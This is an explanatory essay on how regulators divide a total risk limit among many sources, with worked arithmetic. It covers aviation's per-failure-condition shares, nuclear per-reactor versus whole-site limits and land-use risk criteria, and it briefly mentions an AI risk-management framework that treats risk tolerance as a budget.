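# Dividing a total risk limit among many sources: aviation, nuclear power, land-use planning and AI

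## What it means to divide a total risk limit

A total risk limit is the highest risk that a regulator accepts from all sources together over a stated exposure, such as a year or an hour of flight. A source is anything that adds to the total, such as a way for an aircraft to fail, a nuclear reactor, a chemical plant or an AI model. Regulators usually license one plant or aircraft type at a time, so they need a rule for each source's share, which is how much of the total it may use. Suppose a region has twenty chemical plants, each operating right at its limit of one fatal accident in 100,000 years. Together they would produce a fatal accident about once in 5,000 years. If the people of the region had meant one in 100,000 years as the limit for all their industry, they would face twenty times the risk they agreed to.

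Some rules limit the risk from each source but not the number of sources. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk acceptance criteria* describes a German example for new transport systems, called minimum endogenous mortality. The rule starts from the age group with the lowest risk of death from causes such as work, machines, transport and sport. That group is children between 5 and 15, whose risk the rule puts at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new transport system may add at most 1 in 100,000 a year, or 5 per cent of that risk. Twenty systems that each added the maximum to the same child's risk would double it.

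Other rules of the same form allow a smaller addition. *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* (Duijm, 2009), a review for the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, reports an earlier Danish recommendation of 1 in a million a year for a plant's most endangered neighbour. One argument for that figure was that it adds no more than about 1 per cent to the risk of death of a child aged 10 to 15. For nuclear plants, *Quantitative safety goals as a basis for decision making* (Berg, 2008) gives a typical goal of about 0.1 per cent of existing risks. At these levels it would take about a hundred plants or a thousand reactors to double the baseline risk, but the rules still set no total unless someone specifies how many sources there will be.

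### Frequency, probability and exposure

A frequency is the number of accidents expected per unit of exposure, while a probability is the chance that at least one happens during a given exposure. Duijm explains that a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year means one accident on average in 10,000 years at one plant, or one a year among 10,000 similar plants. The accident could still happen at any time, including tomorrow.

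For rare events over short periods, frequency and probability are almost the same, and engineers use them interchangeably. Over long periods they differ. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected number in 10,000 years is one, but the chance of at least one is only about 63 per cent, because some 10,000-year periods contain two or more accidents and others none. A frequency can also exceed 1, which a probability can't.

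A risk limit set per unit of exposure keeps the yearly total steady only while the amount of exposure stays the same. Aviation regulators count risk per flight hour, nuclear regulators per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), and rules about the public per person-year. At the aviation figure of one in a billion per flight hour for a single kind of catastrophic failure, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year would have that failure once in a hundred years on average. If traffic grew tenfold, the average would rise to once every ten years, even though each aircraft was as safe as before.

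### Risk to one person and risk to many

Individual risk is the yearly chance that an accident kills a person at a given place. Analysts calculate it for an imaginary person who stands there all year without shelter, so the figure describes the place whether or not anyone lives there. A risk contour is a line on a map through places with equal individual risk. Societal risk is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number of people. Analysts draw it as an F-N curve, with the number of deaths N on the horizontal axis and the frequency F of accidents at least that deadly on the vertical axis. According to IGEM, the British institution of gas engineers and managers, individual risk concerns one person and many possible events, while societal risk concerns many people and the same event.

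Regulators often limit both individual and societal risk. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Safety Standards* explains that a limit on individual risk stops a few people from carrying a disproportionate risk, while a limit on societal risk curbs large accidents. A gas store beside one farmhouse can be very dangerous for the farmer but add very little societal risk. At a stadium some way outside a plant's highest risk contours, each spectator's risk is small, but one toxic cloud could reach thousands of people.

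Britain's Health and Safety Executive, as quoted by Haugen and Rausand, regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It also matters here whether one counts accidents at one plant or at several, because twenty plants exactly at that limit would together produce such an accident about once in 250 years.

A cruder measure is the expected number of deaths a year, which analysts calculate by multiplying the individual risk at each place by the number of people there and adding the results. It treats a hundred accidents with one death each the same as one accident with a hundred deaths, but many regulators are stricter about the single large accident. According to Berg, the Dutch limit on societal risk for an industrial plant is 1 in 100,000 a year for ten deaths and 1 in 10 million a year for a hundred, so the permitted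 frequency falls by a factor of a hundred when the number of deaths rises by a factor of ten.

### Adding the sources up

Write f₁, f₂, … fₙ for the yearly frequencies of accidents at n sources. The expected number of accidents a year is

f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

and this is true however the sources depend on one another. Over a very long run of years each accident belongs to one source and counts once, so the averages simply add.

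The chance of at least one accident in a year obeys a weaker rule. With p₁, p₂, … pₙ for the yearly probabilities,

P(at least one accident) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

The sum can be too high but never too low, because it counts a year with two plant explosions twice, once for each plant, even though that is only one year with an accident. Mathematicians call this the union bound.

Adding the probabilities of separate accidents overstates the chance of at least one, by an amount that depends on how often accidents coincide. For twenty independent plants, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident, the sum is 0.0002 and the exact answer is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)²⁰, or about 0.00019998, a negligible difference. The error grows with larger probabilities, and PTC's *Cut Set Summation*, a page from the manual of an engineering software package, warns that the sum can exceed 1. PTC's *Application Example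 for FTA Calculation Methods* describes a system that three combinations of component failures can bring down, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.06. The sum is 0.21. If the combinations were independent, the answer would be 0.1963, but they overlap, so the exact answer is 0.1855.

Dependence can make the gap much larger. If the twenty plants can only be destroyed all together, by a single shared cause, the chance of at least one accident is 1 in 100,000, a twentieth of the sum. The sum is then a poor estimate, but it is still an upper bound. A regulator who cares only whether any accident happens can therefore ignore dependence and add up the figures, which errs on the cautious side.

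Few regulators care only about that. Suppose each of the twenty plants has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills ten people, which is exactly the Dutch limit for a single plant. The table compares three cases that differ only in what causes the accidents.

| Causes of accidents | Chance of at least one accident in a year | Expected accidents a year | Yearly chance of 200 deaths at once |
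| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All independent | about 1 in 5,000 | 0.0002 | practically nil |
| A tenth of each plant's risk comes from one cause that destroys all twenty | about 1 in 5,500 | 0.0002 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All of it comes from that cause | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 1 in 100,000 |

The expected number of deaths is 0.002 a year in every row, but the rows differ in how many people die at once. If the Dutch line continues at the same slope, it allows an accident with 200 deaths once in 40 million years. The middle row exceeds that frequency by a factor of 40 and the bottom row by a factor of 400. (The Dutch apply their limit to one plant at a time, so it is used here only for comparison. The independent plants, taken together, exceed the limit for ten deaths by a factor of 20.) A shared cause, meaning one event or defect that makes several sources fail together, leaves the sum of the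 frequencies correct but makes the worst accidents much worse.

All this assumes that each plant's figure is complete, including the risk its neighbours add. Suppose two adjacent plants each have an accident frequency of 1 in 100,000 from their own causes, and an accident at either has an even chance of causing one at the other. Engineers call this a domino effect, or knock-on accident. The full figure for each plant is then 1.5 in 100,000, and the expected number of accidents at the pair is 3 in 100,000. Two analysts who each study one plant in isolation will report figures that sum to 2 in 100,000. That sum is still a valid upper bound on the chance of at least one accident, because every knock-on accident needs a first one to start it. But the bound can fail if one plant makes the other more dangerous without having an accident itself. For example, a fire too small to count as an accident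 could tie up the fire crew that both plants rely on, and neither analyst's figure would include the added risk to the other plant.

One bad estimate can also dominate a sum. Analysts working on the same kind of plant can arrive at frequencies that differ by a factor of 100, mostly because they use different data, according to Duijm. If the figure for one of the twenty plants is a hundred times too high, that plant accounts for more than four-fifths of the total. According to the Danish EPA review, the Netherlands responded by requiring every establishment to use the same method and, since January 2008, the same software, on the view that comparable results matter more than results that are correct in absolute terms. That makes sense for ranking plants, but it is less suitable for comparing their sum with a fixed limit, because an error common to all the plants remains in the total.

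### Five ways to set the shares

Regulators have arrived at five main methods.

- Equal shares for an assumed number of sources: the regulator guesses how many sources there will be and divides the total limit by that number, as aviation authorities do with the ways in which an aircraft can fail catastrophically.
- A separate limit for each unit: every reactor or plant must meet the same figure, and nobody adds the figures up.
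- One limit for a whole site or place: the regulator adds up everything that contributes to the risk there and compares the sum with the limit.
- A cap on each source with a higher limit on the sum: no source may use more than a fraction of the total, which leaves room for others, and radiation protection works this way.
- A unit limit worked out from the size of the fleet: the regulator decides how often an accident may happen anywhere among all units of a kind, then divides by the number of units.

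The second method is the easiest to mistake for a complete system, but it does not cap the total risk. International advice that Berg cites sets a target for core damage (an accident that badly damages the reactor core) of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for existing plants and 1 in 100,000 for future ones. A country with fifty reactors can meet this target with fifty times the total risk of a country with one. Similarly, when a limit applies to each type of accident, the total it allows grows with the number of types. Norway's petroleum regulator, in Haugen and Rausand's summary, wants the main safety functions of an installation to fail less than once in 10,000 years for each type of accident, so an installation with ten types on its list may have a total failure rate of up to once in 1,000 years.

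The methods differ in what happens when the twenty plants become forty. If the regulator set equal shares by assuming twenty plants, the total risk doubles unless the regulator notices and divides the limit again. Separate limits for each plant allow the total to double by design. A limit on the whole place still holds, but once the first twenty plants have used it up, a new plant can't be built unless another cuts its risk. With a cap on each source and a limit on the sum, new plants can be built as long as the existing ones have left room under the total, and after that the same restriction applies. A regulator who works from fleet size must halve every plant's limit and decide whether the lower limit applies to plants already running.

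The shares also do not have to be equal. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats an AI developer's risk tolerance as a budget and lets the developer allocate more of it to some capabilities than to others, based partly on expected benefits.

### What remains in dispute

Engineers and regulators disagree about how much shared causes matter. If sources mostly fail independently, a regulator can set shares, add them up and then correct for simultaneous failures. If an earthquake, a flood or a common design defect accounts for even a tenth of each source's risk, the table above suggests that simultaneous failures can be the larger part of the problem, at least for anyone who gives extra weight to large accidents. This was a modelling question until the 2011 tsunami disabled several reactors at Fukushima and made it a regulatory one.

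They also disagree about whether anyone can show that a source keeps within a very small share. The smaller the share, the harder this is. One plant's operating record can't confirm even a total of 1 in 5,000 a year, and a twentieth of that is one accident in 100,000 plant-years. The evidence then has to come largely from models, whose results can differ by the factor of 100 that Duijm reports, and from analysts who know which number they need to reach. Berg thinks it necessary to remind them not to tailor their inputs to the goal. He also notes that most countries treat their nuclear figures as targets rather than sharp boundaries, except the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, which require operators to demonstrate compliance. Using targets is understandable when nobody can measure the risk directly, but if some sources exceed their shares, the total may exceed its limit.

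## Aviation: equal shares for an assumed hundred failure conditions

The aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour comes from British regulators, who divided a total limit for large passenger aircraft equally among an assumed hundred catastrophic failure conditions. A failure condition is a state caused by one or more failures, such as the loss of all flight instruments, and engineers class it by the severity of its effects. Many different faults can lead to the same condition.

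### From one in a million to one in a billion

An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the figure to Concorde. (The FAA is the US Federal Aviation Administration. The document is its circular AC 25.1309-1B, which explains how makers of large aircraft can show that their systems are safe enough.) The British reasoning went like this:

1. Severe accidents from all causes happened about once per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
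2. The aircraft's own systems caused roughly 10 per cent of them. All catastrophic failure conditions together should therefore occur less than once in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.
3. An aircraft has no more than a hundred such conditions. With equal shares, each may use 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The Concorde standard, written in the 1960s, limited the total risk to 10⁻⁷ but set no limit for an individual catastrophic condition. While certifying the aircraft, the regulators found that analysing every hazard to prove that the total stayed below 10⁻⁷ was, in the FAA's words, "an onerous and somewhat impractical task". They solved this in the general British requirements by assuming a hundred such conditions and giving each a fixed share of the total. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982, in its first circular on the subject.

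The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the same arithmetic in its guidance, but says more openly that the number of conditions "was assumed, arbitrarily", because nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets the total until someone has analysed all its systems together. The FAA's history puts the number at "no more than" a hundred, so the total would stay within its limit as long as that maximum holds. EASA puts it at "about" a hundred, an estimate that could be too high or too low. Neither account cites a count from a real aircraft.

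The other two inputs, the accident rate and the 10 per cent, are also rough. Both are estimates to the nearest power of ten, and an error in either changes the result in proportion. If systems had caused 30 per cent of accidents, the same reasoning would have given each condition 3 × 10⁻⁹. EASA justifies the total by arguing that systems in new aircraft shouldn't cause serious accidents more often than systems did in the past. The limit is therefore based on the record of earlier aircraft, and the derivation includes no separate judgement about how much risk passengers should accept.

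### What each severity class allows

The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes. Those with no effect on safety have no limit. The table gives the other four, with the average frequency the FAA accepts for each condition.

| Class | Typical effects | Permitted frequency | Per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | Probable | 10⁻³ or less |
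| Major | Significant loss of safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

From minor to catastrophic, each class has a limit a hundred times stricter than the class before. This makes the choice of class at least as important as the calculation that follows it. If engineers class a catastrophic condition as hazardous, they may accept it at 10⁻⁷ per hour, and that one condition can then use up the whole allowance for all hundred. (Boeing rated the malfunction behind the two 737 MAX crashes below catastrophic.)

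Engineers calculate the hourly figure by dividing the probability that the condition arises on a typical flight by the length of the flight. For a condition that matters only in one phase, such as landing, the FAA applies the limit to each flight, however long it lasts, because averaging over a long cruise would understate a risk that exists only for the last few minutes.

The FAA also defines the classes in words. An extremely improbable condition is one that nobody expects to occur during the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type. Suppose a manufacturer sells a thousand aircraft and each flies 50,000 hours, for a total of 50 million hours. A single condition with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would occur 0.05 times on average, so the definition is reasonable for each condition taken alone. But it does not reflect the total risk, since a hundred such conditions would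 cause five catastrophic failures on average.

The FAA says it would like such a condition never to occur on a transport aircraft of any type, but it decides compliance one type at a time, which leaves a second gap. Ten types with 50 million hours each could all satisfy the definition, and the expected number of occurrences across all ten would be 0.5.

### Why the figures aren't accident rates

The FAA's figures apply only to hazards that engineers can treat statistically, such as the breakdown of components with known failure rates, so they leave out many possible causes of a crash. The FAA states that the figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

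Human error is the largest omission. The FAA considers it infeasible to put probabilities on mistakes by crews or mechanics. If a warning is easy to recognise and the response doesn't overload the crew, the analyst may assume that the crew responds correctly, so the calculated frequency of a failure condition can leave out the chance that they don't.

Mistakes in design and software have no failure rate either. For complex systems, the FAA accepts development assurance, a process of setting, checking and tracing requirements. The process becomes stricter as the possible effects become more severe. The rule also excludes some physical failures that other regulations cover, such as certain flight-control jams and engine rotors that burst through their casing.

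Even a perfect sum over all catastrophic conditions would then be lower than the true rate of accidents that involve aircraft systems. The FAA adds that a calculated value of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the condition can occur. This is a sensible way to treat an engineering estimate, but it weakens the link to the accident limit from which British regulators derived the figure. The FAA now uses that figure as one piece of evidence about a design.

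### No single failure may be catastrophic

Under both the American and the European rule, a catastrophic condition must have a low probability and must not result from any single failure. The FAA tells engineers to assume that any one component can fail on any flight, regardless of its probability, and that the aircraft must survive. A valve that fails once in a trillion hours is well within the 10⁻⁹ limit, but if its failure alone would destroy the aircraft, the design is still unacceptable. Because of this rule, the Concorde standard had no figure for individual catastrophic conditions.

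The FAA allows a narrow exception for failures so implausible that any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude they wouldn't happen. Engineers may not use probabilities to argue for this exception.

Under the FAA's definition, a single failure includes any set of failures that engineers can't show to be independent. Two hydraulic pumps that run off one power supply count as one item if losing the supply stops both. Wrongly assuming independence can make the estimated risk far too low. Two independent channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours (10⁻¹⁰ per hour). If a single fault can disable both once in ten million hours, the rate is about 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is a thousand times higher and equals the total limit for the whole aircraft. Manufacturers use a procedure called common mode analysis to look for such faults.

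The single-failure rule gives some protection that doesn't depend on the assumption of a hundred failure conditions. If there were actually a thousand, each share would be ten times too large, but each condition would still require at least two independent failures.

### Adding up the causes of one condition

Within a single failure condition, the FAA does require adding the probabilities of the different causes. Its circular works through an example in which seven combinations of failures can cause the same catastrophic condition on a 2.5-hour flight. Some of the failures are latent, meaning they stay hidden until a mechanic or an automatic check finds them. A latent failure is dangerous because the aircraft may fly for weeks without one of its defences.

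| Combination | Probabilities of the failures that must coincide | Probability per flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 4 × 10⁻³ (latent) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 × 10⁻⁵ (latent) | 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 × 10⁻⁵ (latent, same component as in 2) | 0.25 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 × 10⁻⁵ (latent, another component) | 0.25 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.125 × 10⁻⁹ |
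| 6 | 1.625 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 × 10⁻⁶ (latent) | 0.002 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 7 | 5 × 10⁻⁵, 4 × 10⁻³ (latent) and 5 × 10⁻⁴ (latent) | 0.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| All seven | | about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ |

Dividing by two and a half hours gives about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, just inside the limit. Nearly half of this comes from the first combination. Its latent component fails at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and goes unchecked for 1,000 hours, which gives the 4 × 10⁻³. If mechanics checked it every 100 hours, the first and seventh combinations would each shrink to a tenth, and the total for the condition would drop to about 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. An engineer can therefore use less of the share by scheduling more frequent checks, without changing the hardware.

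The design in the example meets the limit on total risk but fails two further FAA tests, which apply to pairs of failures where one may stay hidden for more than one flight. The first test requires that the hidden failure be present no more than one time in a thousand, and the component in the first combination exceeds this by a factor of four. The second test covers the failures that would complete the catastrophe once a hidden failure has occurred, and limits their combined rate to about 10⁻⁵ per hour. In combinations 2 and 3, which share a hidden failure, the rate is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The FAA applies these tests because the product of two probabilities can be very low even when one of the two defences is poor.

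### No sum across conditions

EASA's rule requires "any catastrophic failure condition" to be extremely improbable, and the American rule does the same. Both rules limit each condition separately and set no limit for all of them together. The FAA's circular describes a final stage, the aircraft safety assessment, in which the manufacturer reviews the assessments of the separate systems as a whole to confirm that the aircraft meets every requirement. Those requirements still apply to one condition at a time. The FAA also wants manufacturers to look for lesser conditions that become catastrophic when they coincide. This can reveal interactions between systems, but it doesn't add up the risk from all the catastrophic conditions.

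The FAA also allows some tolerance, because failure data are imprecise. Its limit for a catastrophic condition is "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, and it suggests that a figure up to three times higher could qualify. It may accept a larger factor case by case. The next table gives the combined frequency of all catastrophic conditions if each occurs as often as the FAA permits, and the average number of such failures per year in a fleet that flies ten million hours a year.

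| Number of conditions | Each at 10⁻⁹ | Each at 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ (one a year) | 3 × 10⁻⁷ (three a year) |
| 300 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ (three a year) | 9 × 10⁻⁷ (nine a year) |

With 300 conditions and the full tolerance, systems alone would cause catastrophic failures almost as often as the British regulators expected severe accidents from all causes.

Real aircraft should do better than this, because many conditions will come in well under the limit. The total is the number of conditions multiplied by their average frequency, so an aircraft with 300 conditions that average a third of the limit meets the original 10⁻⁷ exactly. The method can even be too strict. An aircraft with one condition at 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 99 others at 10⁻¹⁰ has a total of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, a seventh of what the derivation allows. Yet the one condition exceeds its share, and the manufacturer would normally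 have to redesign the system or persuade the FAA to make an exception. A rule based on the total would let the manufacturer spend its money where it reduces risk most.

Because probabilities are added within each condition but not across conditions, the permitted total also depends on where one condition ends and the next begins. If a manufacturer could treat the seven combinations in the FAA's example as seven conditions, each would have its own limit of 10⁻⁹ and the permitted total would be seven times larger. The FAA guards against this by having engineers start from the aircraft's functions, regardless of the design behind them, and agree the list of conditions with the authority early on. Some judgement is still needed on whether losing a function in cruise and losing it on approach are one condition or two, because the definition of a condition takes account of the phase of flight.

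EASA uses shares because nobody can check the total until all systems have been analysed. That reason is convincing at the start of a project but less so at the end, when the manufacturer has examined every catastrophic condition in detail and usually has a number for it. Adding up those numbers would take very little work. The sum would omit some simple and conventional systems, for which the FAA accepts engineering judgement alone, and it would include any errors in the individual estimates. It would still show whether an aircraft was near 10⁻⁷ or several times above it.

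### The small-aeroplane version

For light aircraft, the FAA repeats the derivation with different inputs. According to the FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), single-engine aeroplanes under 6,000 pounds (about 2.7 tonnes) have a fatal accident in poor visibility about once per 10,000 flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. Systems account for about 10 per cent of these accidents, or 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The FAA then assumes, from past service history, that there are about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions and allots 10⁻⁶ per hour to each. The total is a hundred times higher than for large aircraft, and each share is a thousand times higher because the FAA also divides the total by ten instead of a hundred.

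The FAA sets stricter limits for small aeroplanes as their size and complexity increase, citing lower accident rates. It divides them into four classes, and the limit for a catastrophic failure condition falls from 10⁻⁶ for the simplest single-engine aeroplanes through 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ for small commuter aircraft.

Under the same guidance, an aeroplane with considerably more than ten catastrophic conditions, high performance and many complex systems may get a lower limit, between those for two classes. The FAA treats the number of conditions as a reason to tighten the limit, but doesn't calculate the new limit by dividing 10⁻⁵ by that number. Its circular for large aircraft has no similar provision.

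There is also a safety argument for the looser limits. Pilots' decisions cause most accidents in light aircraft, and the FAA expects better displays and terrain warnings to prevent some of them. It believes that a single strict standard would have made such equipment too expensive for small aeroplanes. It cites a study of a demonstration programme in Alaska that linked the four classes to a lower accident rate, though the guidance gives no figures from the study. If the FAA is right, a regulator can reduce total risk by allowing one source a bigger share, because a display that fails more often than an airliner's may still prevent more accidents than its failures cause. The derivation leaves out this possibility because it fixes the systems' portion at 10 per cent and doesn't include the effect of systems on the other 90 per cent.

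### When another firm modifies the aircraft

Firms other than the manufacturer often modify aircraft after they are built. The manufacturer normally holds both the type certificate, which is the approval of the design, and the safety assessment behind it. A firm that wants to install new cockpit displays, for example, applies for a supplemental type certificate, which covers the change.

The FAA expects the applicant to at least assess how the change affects the existing safety assessment. This may lead to a short statement that the existing assessment still applies, or to a new programme of analysis. If the holder of the type certificate is unwilling to share proprietary data, the applicant may have to write its own assessment of the parts it changes and any parts those affect.

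Fixed shares make this arrangement workable. The modifier needs to show 10⁻⁹ for each catastrophic condition that it adds or alters, and it can do this without knowing how much of the 10⁻⁷ the manufacturer has already used. Under a true limit on the total, the modifier would need those figures, which the manufacturer may keep to itself.

The drawback is that the total can grow without anyone noticing. Suppose an aircraft leaves the factory with a hundred conditions at the limit, and three firms later add five each. All four firms comply, but the total rises by 15 per cent. That increase is small next to the other uncertainties. Interactions are a bigger worry, because a firm that modifies the aircraft without the original data may not know that its new display relies on a sensor the manufacturer counted on as an independent backup. EASA warns in its guidance on cockpit equipment that two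 features it approved separately may be incompatible on the same flight deck.

### The case for fixed shares, and the old count

The best argument for the method is that engineers can work on each system without waiting for the rest. Early in a project, they list the aircraft's functions and assess what would happen if each failed. The severity of the effect determines how often the failure is permitted to occur. A brake supplier then has a firm target before anyone has designed the autopilot, and the target stays the same if the autopilot turns out worse than planned. If the manufacturer instead divided a total risk limit among suppliers, one supplier exceeding its share late in the project could force changes to designs that others had already finished. Suppliers would also have a strong reason to bargain for larger shares, which fixed targets avoid.

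The method can also tolerate a fairly large error in the count. If there are three times as many conditions as assumed, the total is at most three times as high. Even an exact count wouldn't make the total exact, because the FAA says data on component failures are rarely precise enough for accurate estimates. It allows the factor of three for this reason.

Still, the figure of a hundred dates from the certification of Concorde. According to the FAA, designers of later aircraft added more functions that the aircraft can't safely lose, and the agency began to assign probabilities to system failures in 1982 chiefly to keep this growth from making catastrophic accidents more likely. A fixed share for each failure condition can't ensure that by itself, because every new condition adds another 10⁻⁹ to the total allowed. The 2024 circular doesn't give a newer count, and EASA still uses the hundred.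 The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that EASA has also extended the 10⁻⁹ share to catastrophic failures in the stricter category of its rules for vertical take-off aircraft.

The FAA says it has kept the Concorde figures because service experience shows that the safety of aircraft systems "continues to be acceptable" when manufacturers combine fail-safe design with its numerical and qualitative guidance. This is a strong answer for existing aircraft, because the total limit was about accidents, and the accident record includes those caused by design errors and human mistakes, which the calculations omit. If aircraft had far too many failure conditions at their limits, the extra accidents should eventually appear in the record.

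But we can't tell from the record which part of the guidance kept accidents rare. The single-failure rule, cautious estimates and careful maintenance may have done so even if the shares were too large. Evidence about a new aircraft type also takes a long time to accumulate. At a total of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, the type would have its first catastrophic system failure after about 3.3 million flight hours on average, compared with 10 million at the intended 10⁻⁷. A manufacturer could deliver hundreds of aircraft before the difference became visible, and one early accident would be weak evidence for either figure. Even a low accident rate per hour doesn't determine how many accidents a year are acceptable once traffic has grown.

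If a new airliner had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, the FAA could update its assumed count from 100 to 300, which would reduce each condition's share of the 10⁻⁷ total to about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. But under today's tolerance, it could still accept a condition at three times that share, or about 10⁻⁹. To hold the total at 10⁻⁷, the FAA would also have to drop the tolerance or ask manufacturers to add up their results at the end.

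## Nuclear power: a limit for each reactor or for the whole site

Nuclear regulators add up risks that aviation regulators treat separately. Their main measure of a reactor's risk is core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that badly damage the core. Engineers calculate it with a probabilistic safety assessment. They start from events such as a burst pipe or a power cut, work out which combinations of failures could then damage the core, and add up the frequencies of those combinations. Because the limit applies to the total, a reactor with three hundred such combinations is allowed no higher a core damage frequency than a reactor with one hundred.

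Most countries limit the risk from each reactor separately and don't add up the risks from all the reactors on a site, even where six or eight stand side by side and the people nearby are exposed to all of them. Regulators and engineers have argued since the early 1980s about whether to limit the risk from the whole site as well, and they still don't agree on what the limit should be.

### How the American health goals became reactor limits

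In 1973 American regulatory staff suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC's expert Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards drew up trial goals, including a limit of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years on large-scale melting of the fuel. The committee doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency with high confidence, given sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures, so it added a separate limit on large releases of radioactive material after a melt.

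The NRC adopted its final policy in 1986, with two numerical goals for health:

- A neighbour's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- The risk of death from cancer caused by the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Chilk (1990) explained in *SECY-89-102*, a memorandum on putting the goals into practice, that the commissioners wanted to define a level of risk that was safe enough and hoped this would raise public confidence. Kim and Kim (2018) report in *Analysis of different quantitative safety goals for nuclear power plants* that many industry commenters had preferred 1 per cent.

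Checking a plant directly against these goals takes a very large calculation, because analysts must trace radioactive material through the weather to the people it reaches. The NRC therefore uses two simpler figures: a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, and a frequency of 10⁻⁵ for large early releases, which happen before people nearby have had time to protect themselves. Kim and Kim set out the arithmetic that connects these figures to the health goals. The last row of the table, added here, divides each goal by the risk from one reactor.

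| | Prompt death, within one mile | Death from cancer, within ten miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly US risk from other causes | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 19 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Health goal (0.1 per cent) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | about 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Permitted frequency of the accident | 10⁻⁵ (large early release) | 10⁻⁴ (core damage) |
| Chance that the accident kills a given neighbour | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Yearly risk from one reactor | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
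| Reactors that fit within the goal | 1.7 | 5 |

One reactor at its limits meets both goals, but two such reactors would together create a 6 × 10⁻⁷ chance of prompt death, which exceeds the goal. Most sites should have more margin than this, because the chances of death in the fourth row are the highest that the NRC found in a study of five plants. Many reactors also pose less risk than their limits allow.

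### The case for judging each reactor alone

When the NRC drafted its goals, some people argued that it should apply them to each site. According to *Multi-unit risk assessment of nuclear power plants* (Yang, 2018), the NRC refused because a reactor on a shared site would have had to meet a stricter standard than an identical reactor standing alone, and it did not want a bias against sites with several reactors. The decision treats reactors equally, but it lets the permitted risk to a neighbour grow with the number of reactors on the site. This is hard to defend on health grounds alone, since the goals are about the neighbour's risk.

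A limit on each reactor makes it clear who has to act. Yang notes that separate organisations may run the reactors at one site. Under a shared limit, one operator could use up most of the allowance, and another might have to pay for improvements to a reactor that was already safer. Anyone adding a reactor would also need accident figures from all the others. Firms that modify aircraft avoid this difficulty because aviation uses fixed shares.

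Methods for assessing single reactors are also much better developed than those for assessing several together. Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026), in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, an overview of practice in more than twenty organisations, say that regulators set their goals per reactor largely because analysts assessed each reactor separately. Silva and Sugawara (2018), in *Reconsideration of PRA Framework*, think analysts should continue to do so. A model of several reactors can need many times as much data as a model of one, in some cases a few orders of magnitude more. Few teams have all the skills needed to calculate the health effects. Regulators who already struggle with the uncertainties for one reactor would also find the results for several even harder to interpret.

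Silva and Sugawara would keep the numerical model for one reactor and use scores or descriptions for most effects between reactors, which experts from several fields would then discuss. The only such effect they think may be worth quantifying is how neighbouring reactors change the size and timing of a release. Their objections to a full model are reasonable, but scores and descriptions can't be added to a frequency, so this approach can't show whether a site stays within a numerical limit.

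Regulators also use rules that protect against accidents at several reactors without requiring estimates of how often they occur. *Holistic Approach to Multi-Unit Site Risk Assessment* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2017) describes two American rules. Reactors may share safety equipment only if the operator shows that sharing won't significantly impair the equipment's function, including when one reactor has an accident and the others must shut down. If reactors are so closely connected that an accident in one could affect another, the operator must size the exclusion zone around the site as if all of them released radioactive material at once. Kim and colleagues suspect that operators used to justify shared equipment without properly considering extreme natural hazards, which can cut power and communications and keep staff from reaching the equipment.

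Finally, some argue that the total is small enough at sites with only a few reactors. The NRC made a deliberately cautious estimate after the Fukushima accident of 2011. For a site with n reactors, as Yang reports it, the formula is

site risk < n × (risk to one reactor from causes that strike all of them) + n² × (risk to one reactor from its own causes).

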